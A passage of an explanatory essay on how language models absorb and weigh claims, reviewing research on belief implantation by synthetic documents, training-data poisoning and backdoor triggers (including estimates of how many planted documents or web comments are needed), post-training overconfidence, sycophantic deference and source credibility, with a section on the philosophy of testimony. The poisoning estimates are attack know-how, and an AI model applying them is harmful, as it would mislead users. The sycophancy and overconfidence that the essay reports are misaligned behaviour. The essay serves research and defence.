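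So forty rewrites of the Ostrey press release might raise a model's confidence about as much as forty independent reports, at least when a user asks about the figure directly. (Repetition within a prompt is a separate matter, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.)

Documents also instilled the belief better when they agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests. Slocum and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because the documents sounded less authoritative, since the rewriting also made them more generic.

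### Whether training keeps track of who said what

In ordinary pretraining, a claim's source appears only as part of the text. If an article says that the health office reported a fall of a third, the model can learn that the office reported it. But when another article gives the figure without attribution, nothing in that article connects the figure to the office.

Training can nevertheless teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each statement introducing an alias began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string, the reliable one, agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while statements with the other contradicted them. The researchers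 then trained the model on statements introducing new aliases, each with one of the two strings, but without questions and answers. The model later answered questions about the new people better if their aliases had come with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned the difference in the earlier training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model has learned how much to learn from each kind of statement without anyone training it to do so. The effect was small and became noticeable only at about a billion parameters. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on aliases introduced with a completely new string than on those introduced with the reliable string, a result that remains unexplained.

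Even if large models do this with real sources, it may not help much on contested claims. The model learned to treat the string as reliable because it agreed with the rest of the training text. In a public dispute, a model could learn to treat a source as reliable because it agrees with whichever side publishes more.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their much larger model and found little. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one in particular, and the attribution made no real difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims.

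Explicit warnings did little better. The researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. It avoided absorbing the claims only when the researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true.

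A short correction above an otherwise unchanged article may therefore do little to stop a model from learning the article's claim. The same may not be true of a good fact-check, which argues against the claim throughout, whereas the documents in this experiment asserted it after the first few lines.

Some developers have tried adding source labels during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address before its text helps a model learn more from the same amount of text. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without addresses on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the site name and the rest of the address both contributed to the improvement.

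These gains probably don't come from learning which sites are reliable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, topic labels such as "gaming forum" worked almost as well as addresses, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from topic labels, but it also found none from scores for educational quality, which are closer to a rating of reliability. These experiments measured general performance, not whether the models gave more weight to better sources.

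### How few planted documents can alter a model

If training responds to repetition and mostly ignores credibility, someone could try to change a model's answers by publishing text for it to learn from. The best-known figure for how much text this takes, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The planted documents taught models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. This worked with 250 documents on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

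That result concerns a new habit tied to a phrase that no other document discusses. Changing the answer to an ordinary question probably takes more documents, because the planted text must compete with what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to establish a false claim. They also trained an already finished model on these documents, which made up half of the new text, so the same number would be far more diluted in pretraining.

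An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up there. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 comments, which is feasible with automated posting. Planting 2,000 would take about 1.5 million. Even a small share of false medical text may be enough to make a model more harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change.

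*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested the effect of training a model on a real public claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages of these posts, less than 2% of the total, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The 15 answers were spread unevenly across three training runs, with 5, 2 and 8 out of 12.

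Answers that no longer gave the false number still included the story of the arrests. In a further test, the training text gave the correct figure of 24, but its misleading wording about arrests was still enough to produce the claim.

A direct question may not show how much a planted claim affects a model's other answers. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95% of the time. The researchers then used the models' answers to yes-or-no questions to pick each capital from eight cities. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

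Conversely, after fewer false statements, the smallest model switched from the right city to the false one in 63 games, and in 26 of these it still preferred the right capital when asked directly. Using a threshold assumes that a model has one level of confidence in a claim, but these models behaved as if their confidence in the same claim depended on the task.

### What post-training does to confidence

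The post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions often makes its confidence less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, whether they answered in a word, in a sentence or after reasoning.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training on about 22,000 factual questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and it also grew substantially for the other four models. Before post-training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. Afterwards, each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

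These multiples are somewhat unstable because the starting numbers are so small. The increase for Qwen3-8B was 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in one with different prompts. The post-trained models also answered fewer questions correctly, which leaves more errors of every kind. The confidence measure, average token probability, can also rise simply because a model phrases its answers more consistently.

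But phrasing can't explain everything they found. When they sampled ten more answers to the questions that the post-trained models had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning that the same invented answer came back. A measure based on how much sampled answers vary in meaning had a discrimination score of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51, barely above chance, afterwards. If that holds more widely, choosing a different threshold would not solve the problem.

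The chat format accounts for part of the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. But when Huang and colleagues removed the chat format, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pretrained versions.

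The rest probably comes from what post-training rewards. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more probable than the worse one. Huang and colleagues argue that the standard objective widens this gap in probability without limit, even when the model has no good grounds for the preferred reply. Capping the gap reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% in one model.

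Rewarding correct final answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and it became overconfident in wrong answers too. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly every answer would pass a 90% threshold.

### Whether a model can report the grounds of a belief

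If a model could say where a belief came from, a user could check the source, but the available evidence is not encouraging. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models struggled to answer in a single reply, though a longer conversation with a second model helped. They also mentioned the planted claim about as often when asked for true information as when asked for false. This suggests that they mentioned it because training had made the subject prominent, not because they could identify what had changed.

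Asking about "surprising beliefs" worked much better, apparently because the synthetic documents so often described their claims as surprising. But developers can't count on real misinformation to contain such descriptions.

The models could repeat the reasons given in the documents. One set of documents claimed that stock traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and attributed the discovery to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. When asked to improve some trading software, the trained model cited her 2018 research as the basis for its design. In debates, models defended planted claims with similar supporting details.

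These experiments planted one claim at a time, late in training, so they don't show what a model can report about beliefs formed in ordinary pretraining. But next-token training doesn't obviously reward recording how many documents contained a claim or which were copied from others. A model asked about Ostrey might well answer that the figure came from the town's health office, since many of the articles would mention it. It probably couldn't report that all forty articles relied on the same press release, unless some of them included that fact.

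## How models weigh sources they are shown

A system with web search can put the Ostrey press release, the stove-makers' objection and several of the news articles into the prompt together, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it retained from training. Several recent experiments test which features of a source affect how much weight a model gives it.

### Credibility cues in people

Most of these experiments borrow their designs from psychology. People seldom check a claim from scratch and instead rely on credibility cues, which are features of a source or text that they take as signs of reliability. Reputation is one such cue. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed in 1951 that the influence of similar content depends on who it seems to come from, and later studies found that people follow an adviser more closely if the adviser has been right before. People also tend to believe statements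 that are easy to read, take precise numbers as a sign of confidence, and go along with a majority. Repeating a statement even once makes it seem more accurate, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

These cues are useful because they often accompany reliability, but they are easy to fake, for example by adding a decimal place to a number. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) mentions experiments in which meaningless equations raised non-experts' opinion of research and irrelevant neuroscience made flawed explanations more convincing. A model trained on human writing and on human ratings of its replies may have acquired similar habits.

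### Track records and labels

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested a simple form of reputation, a source's record of past successes. They wrote 500 invented cases in which two sources disagree, for instance about which of two cabinets holds a reference binder. One source had been right seven times out of eight, and the other four times out of eight. The researchers asked 13 models, in separate conversations, which source had the better record and which answer the evidence better supported. They then swapped only the two records and asked again.

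The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. It omits the other five, which were smaller and identified the better record less reliably. An effect of 100 points means the model always chose the answer from the source with the better record, and an effect of zero means the swap made no overall difference to its choices.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap on choices (points) |
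|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues mark neither answer as correct, because nothing in these cases settles the question. But the records clearly favour one side. If the better source is right 7/8 of the time, the other is right half the time, and only two answers are possible, then the odds in favour of the better source's answer are

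(7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 to 1

Eight past reports are a small sample, which lowers these odds somewhat, and each case also includes a trusted earlier record that might favour one answer. Still, a model that never changes its choice seems not to be using information that it can find when asked.

Some of the models read the records less accurately than the middle column suggests. When the two sources had equally good or equally bad records, Qwen3.8-27B identified them as equal in no more than 3% of cases, and it gave both sources' exact scores correctly only 36% of the time. But GPT-5.4 gave a source's exact score correctly 95% of the time and still hardly used it, so misreading the records can't explain its result.

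Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested how models respond when they are told only how reliable a source is and which answer it chose. They used multiple-choice exam questions, which models can draw on their own knowledge to answer. Each model first answered a question unaided. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a source that is correct 20, 50 or 90% of the time had chosen a particular option, without revealing that the option was wrong. They counted how often a model that had been right switched to that option.

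| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching isn't necessarily a mistake here, because the model can't know that the source is wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and option X 5%. Suppose also that when the source errs, it is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options. By Bayes' rule, learning that a 90% reliable source chose X should raise the probability of X to 81% and lower that of the model's own answer to 12%. With a 50% reliable source, X rises only to 32%, and the model's own answer remains more likely at 43%. With a 20% reliable source, X rises to 11%.

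A sensible model should therefore switch much more often at 90% than at 20%, as Gemma did. The right switching rate also depends on the model's initial confidence, so GPT-5.4's flat rates could reflect confidence in its answers. But GPT-5.4 also neglected track records in the binder cases, where it had no prior knowledge to justify such confidence. Qwen3-32B's rates are hard to defend at any level of confidence, since it followed a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is usually right.

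More recent models seem to do better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

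How a source is labeled can have a large effect on a model's answer, even when the model isn't shown the source's track record. In the study by Ravikiran and Vohra, models abandoned a correct answer 41.1% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, but only 12.5% of the time when told that most people had.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared labels more systematically. They gave 13 open models two tables from different invented sources that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organisation. The researchers then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability each model gave each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.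 In the Ostrey case, a model with these preferences would probably favour the health office over a resident who had done a more careful analysis.

A model asked which of two sources is more credible doesn't always choose the one it follows. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, the model's stated preference was the reverse of the one it had shown with the tables.

### Copies and independent reports

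Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies, like the forty Ostrey articles, differently from independent reports. They started with one messenger passing on one observation. Next, the messenger repeated it, then a second messenger passed on the same observation, and finally the second messenger passed on an independent one instead.

Most models responded mainly to whether the second report was independent. For GPT-5.4, repetition raised the share of choices for the reported answer by 2.7 points, a second messenger raised it by 1.3, and making the second report independent raised it by 75. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-27B were 2, 5.7 and 58.7, so it was quite sensitive to independence even though it ignored track records almost completely. Claude Opus 4.7 was more susceptible to repetition, which shifted its choices by 17.3 points, compared with 27 for independence.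 GPT-6 Sol chose the reported answer 23 points less often after a repetition, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain this drop.

These results are encouraging, but the prompts stated which observation each message came from. Many news articles don't give that information.

Schuster and colleagues found a much greater weakness for repetition. They set a table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media, and varied how the social media side appeared:

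- Two different accounts each had their own copy of the table. All 13 models now favoured the accounts, with an average shift of 33.9 points.
- The same two accounts appeared above a single copy. The models stayed with the agency, and the average shift was only 6.2 points.
- One account's table appeared twice. The models again favoured the account, with an average shift of 30 points.

A second copy of the text thus influenced the models far more than a second account supporting it. If the two accounts were based on separate checks of the fact, this is almost the reverse of how the models should have weighed the evidence. In most models, a repeated table with no named source even outweighed a table with a named source.

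These models were older than most that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the prompts contained only tables, with no explanation of where either account got its information. A model that isn't told where a text came from may rely instead on how often the text appears. That would be a problem in the Ostrey case, where a search could easily return ten versions of the press release and one copy of the objection.

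### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley tested whether models check the numbers that make a source look rigorous. They put six models into an invented workplace chat in which four sources give conflicting estimates of customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. The model had to produce a single estimate. The researchers measured the influence of one source, an analyst, as

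(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

If the analyst reports 75% retention, the others average 46% and the model answers 65%, the analyst's weight is 19/29, or 0.66.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a claim with no support had little influence on the models. The claim had much more influence when the analyst described a plausible method, and still more when the analyst also gave valid statistics. Adding impossible statistics instead of valid ones produced about 74% as large an increase. Technical language describing an unsuitable method added very little, so jargon alone doesn't explain the increases.

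The impossible statistics differed in how easy they were to spot. In the retention case, the analyst gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, where sampling error would ordinarily give about 73.3 to 76.7%. In the advertising case, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 regions, so the p-value could not have been below about 0.0003. In the disease case, a correlation of 0.97 was higher than was possible given the noise in the measurements.

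Pradhan and Goley also showed the models each claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics in a single claim but fail to use this ability when several sources disagree. The results for each setting support only part of that conclusion. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5. Its last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement.

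| Setting | Named the flaw when the claim stood alone | Analyst's share, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention setting, Opus 4.5 gave the impossible interval no extra credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved almost identically, while the other three models gave it partial credit. In the advertising setting, Opus 4.5 was misled, but it had rarely found the flaw even in isolation, so this result says little about whether it failed to use an ability it had. The disease setting is the best evidence of such a failure. Opus 4.5 nearly always recognised the impossible correlation when reviewing it alone, yet in the chat the analyst influenced it more with that correlation than with a realistic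 one.

The comparison with isolation has another weakness. The review prompt removed the other sources and added an instruction to look for errors, so either change could explain the better detection.

Models that questioned a source in their written reasoning often endorsed it anyway. In the retention setting, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in 12 to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those. In one case, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous".

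To find out why the check so often fails, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to tell valid from impossible statistics in one setting, then tested them in another. The classifiers' average discrimination scores were 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim stood alone, but fell to 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, in the chat. This suggests that the models mostly don't carry out the check while reading the chat, so they fail at estimating the support rather than at acting on a sound estimate. However, the test could have missed a signal specific to one setting.

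Disclosing conflicts of interest shifted the analyst's weight by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a method and valid statistics. A model that behaves this way might give little weight to the fact that the main objection in Ostrey comes from people who sell stoves.

### A poor source with no rival

In the cases so far, each model had at least two answers to choose between. An evidentiary threshold may also require a model to reject a claim when no better one is available, which seems harder.

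For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) created documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They told models in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the right response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, models had to write a factual summary based on two such documents, and failed if they included a fact found only in the unreliable one. The table shows error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source.

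| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction against *Britannica* | Summary using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia's figure over the story's, but it almost always repeated the story's when it had no other figure. It could rank the sources, but it did not apply a minimum standard to them. Summaries were similarly difficult because the unreliable document often contained a fact that no other document contradicted.

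All four models are now old, and the task is a little artificial. A model asked for the budget of an agency that exists only in a story might reasonably take the question to be about the story, despite instructions to the contrary. The scoring for conflicting sources also penalised caution by counting "I don't know" as an error. On pairs of mostly real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but it abstained 22% of the time, so it seldom gave the wrong figure.

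Schuster and colleagues also found that models tended not to abstain. When they added the option "Can't be answered" to their conflicting tables, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% on average, even when the tables had no named sources and nothing else favoured either one. Larger models gave it a higher probability. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them.

### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

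If models neglect useful cues by default, a prompt might correct this. Zhang and colleagues tested several prompt additions on three Qwen models. One restated the relevant facts just before the question. Another arranged the same facts in a ledger, sorted by source and type of evidence. A third added to the ledger a general rule to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. The rule also stated that repeated reports from the same underlying evidence do not corroborate one another.

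Restating the facts raised the effect of swapping track records from 1 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the ledger did not clearly change this effect further. Adding the rule to the ledger raised it by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B, to about 65 in both. So these models could use track records, and did so once instructed that track records mattered. The rule also made them more responsive to independent evidence.

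Track records still had an effect of less than 1 point on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B throughout all these changes. But the rule did affect the model, raising its response to independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

Pradhan and Goley were more pessimistic about prompting. They tried a general request to evaluate all sources critically, a prompt to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and a checklist of the kinds of flaw present in the experiment. They concluded that even the checklist produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". The table shows the analyst's weight with no added prompt, and how much the consistency prompt and the checklist each changed it.

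| Model | Impossible statistics: initial weight | Consistency prompt | Checklist | Valid statistics: initial weight | Consistency prompt | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 0.72 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | −0.04 | +0.12 | 0.24 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
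| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | −0.19 | +0.05 | 0.71 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | −0.19 | −0.22 | 0.58 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

The general request had little effect on most models and never lowered the weight of impossible statistics by more than 0.02. With the consistency prompt, Sonnet 4.5, OLMo and GPT-5.4 reduced the weight of valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts, which can fairly be called "blanket skepticism." Opus 4.5 was more selective, reducing the weight of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05.

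The checklist results fit the conclusion even less well. GPT-5.4 gave impossible statistics 0.22 less weight and valid ones only 0.04 less. Qwen 32B and OLMo gave both kinds more weight, the opposite of scepticism. The gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The smaller changes may be noise, since the researchers give no margins of error. The figures also combine all three settings, including the advertising one, where the models could rarely find the flaw and no prompt was likely to help much.

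The checklist therefore made several models more selective, but it also made them trust valid evidence somewhat less. It fell far short of solving the problem, since Sonnet 4.5 still gave impossible statistics a weight of 0.19 with the checklist, while the weight it gave valid ones fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Pradhan and Goley describe the checklist as deliberately unrealistic, because a developer would have to know in advance what kinds of flaw to expect.

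Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence of blanket scepticism. They told models not to defer to users, without mentioning other sources. This made the models less willing to accept answers from users, but also from experts, textbooks and search tools. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models). The same pattern appeared across models without any added prompt. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 often kept a wrong answer by resisting them.

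The researchers found a likely reason in two small open models. When they zeroed 1,000 parameters chosen only for their role in deferring to users, the models also became less responsive to credible sources. At least in these models, deferring to a user and learning from an expert apparently rely on some of the same parameters.

Telling models to disregard repetition has had limited success. Schuster and colleagues prompted models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition in Qwen models, but in most cases didn't restore their original preferences. The researchers had more success training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with repeated tables as it had given without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

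### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure influence. Zhang and colleagues recorded only which answer a model chose. If swapping two track records raises the probability of an answer from 10% to 40%, the model rejects that answer both times, so the measured effect is zero. Schuster and colleagues recorded probabilities and would have measured the same change as 30 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B's score of zero therefore shows that track records never changed its choice, but they may still have changed the probabilities it assigned to the answers.

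The models in the 13-model comparison also ran under different conditions. The Qwen models answered without a separate reasoning stage, while commercial models such as GPT-6 Sol used their providers' normal settings. The contrast between 0 and 100 points may partly reflect these settings as well as differences between the models. Reasoning seems to help with ranking sources, since the reasoning models in the SMeL Test were much better at resolving contradictions. But it did little to help models discount impossible statistics. When Pradhan and Goley switched reasoning on and off in four models, the weight given to impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the weight given to valid ones in both conditions.

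This difference probably depends on what the model has to work out for itself. The binder cases state each source's score, so the model only has to compare seven with four. To reject the retention interval, it has to notice that the interval needs checking, calculate a plausible width from the sample size, and discount an otherwise impressive source. Prompts that help tend to supply one of these steps. The rule in the Qwen experiment specified which features mattered, and the prompt had already listed the facts to apply it to.

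An instruction to assert only "well substantiated" claims does neither. A model with forty Ostrey articles in its prompt would have to check where the figure came from without being told to, and then trace each article to the press release. If the articles don't mention the press release, the model might infer a common source from their shared wording and identical figures, but none of these experiments tested that.

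## Whether a reader of testimony can check its own sources

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another, in speech or in writing, and not only in court. Most of what people know about history, medicine and distant places comes from testimony. A language model depends on it even more, because people wrote nearly all of its training text and the pages in its prompt. The experiments above show which signs of reliability models respond to. Could a reader who learned about those signs from other writers find out whether they are good ones? Philosophers first asked this question about human hearers.

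### Trust that needs reasons

Reductionism holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, and that these reasons must ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. David Hume gave the classic version in *Of Miracles* (1748), arguing that people believe witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. A hearer should therefore trust a report less when the witnesses are few, contradict one another or have an interest in what they affirm. Hume accepted that good reasoning of this kind can lead to a false belief. He thought, for example, that an Indian prince who had never experienced frost "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of it.

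The main argument for reductionism is that the alternative makes people gullible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. If trust needs no reasons, a reader who knows nothing against the blogger is justified in believing whatever the blogger says.

The standard objection is that nobody has done enough checking. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born or made the observations that show that the stars are far away. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, calls this the circular-or-scarce problem. A hearer's argument that people tell the truth is circular if her evidence includes things other people told her, but she has too little evidence if she uses only what she has observed herself.

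Goldman (2001) gives a partial answer in *Experts*, noting that young children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. A child can see that the speaker sees the cat too, and so gets early evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest reductionism. She concedes that no one can show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony. But she argues that a hearer needs to show only that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular claim. Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy if she is sincere and competent, which requires that she would be right if she sincerely made the claim. The hearer's evidence may include testimony, as long as none of it comes from that speaker.

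Fricker thinks that, in practice, hearers monitor speakers for signs of insincerity, often without noticing. They may presume competence on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast, but they need specific knowledge of the speaker on subjects where people are often wrong. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) replies that research on lie detection undermines this view, because monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. This is a serious objection to relying on a speaker's manner, but a weaker objection to checking competence, for example by finding out whether the speaker was there.

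### Trust by default

Anti-reductionism holds that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others, which he called the principle of credulity. In a passage of his *Inquiry* reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he says credulity appears almost in infancy and helps make people fit for education. Reid's best argument compares testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable, and whatever justifies that trust seems to justify trust in testimony too.

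Coady argues that a shared language would be impossible if testimony were not mostly true. To learn what a word means, a listener has to match people's use of it with the things they are talking about, and this seems to work only if they usually speak truly. Shogenji answers that the listener can treat truthfulness as a hypothesis. Suppose she guesses that "amer" means bitter and that speakers are generally truthful. Together, these guesses predict that people will say "amer" when they taste things that she also finds bitter. Each time this happens, both guesses become more probable, so she can test them without taking either for granted, as long as she can taste the things herself.

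Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993) entitles people to accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) explains that the principle relies on two default entitlements, one to trust one's own understanding of the words and the other to trust the rationality of their source. Burge first held that the entitlement to accept statements could be independent of all sense experience. According to *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018), he had given up that claim by 2011 but kept the principle. On this view, the entitlement rests on a competence for learning from others that is reliable in normal conditions, and the hearer doesn't have to prove that it is reliable.

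In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which seems to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report but also has no idea whether aliens write diaries, jokes or fiction, or whether their words mean what English words mean. It therefore seems irrational for the finder to believe the report.

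Lackey's own view, in *Learning from Words* (2008), lies between the two camps. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make trust not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. On this view, a traveller can learn the way to her hotel from a reliable stranger she knows almost nothing about, because she knows a little about how people answer such questions. For someone trying to follow an evidentiary threshold, the weakness of the view is that the hearer may be unable to tell whether the speaker is reliable. Two travellers could have the same evidence, but only one might be justified because the other happened to ask a liar.

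The dispute matters less when sources conflict. Goldman points out that a default right to believe each of two speakers does not help when they contradict each other, since no one is entitled to believe both. In the Ostrey case, a reader who starts by trusting both the health office and the stove-makers' association still has to find out which deserves more trust.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman's paper is about a novice who must choose between two experts and can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

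- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the two experts by third parties, including their credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- track records

A novice can't easily use experts' arguments to judge between them, because many of the premises lie within the experts' field and she can't tell whether they are true. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some sign that the first knows more. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign, because people can be coached to give them.

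An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of nonprofit-funded studies but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can use such information to judge which way an expert may lean, but not whether the expert is wrong in a particular case. It is also little help if everyone in a field shares the same bias.

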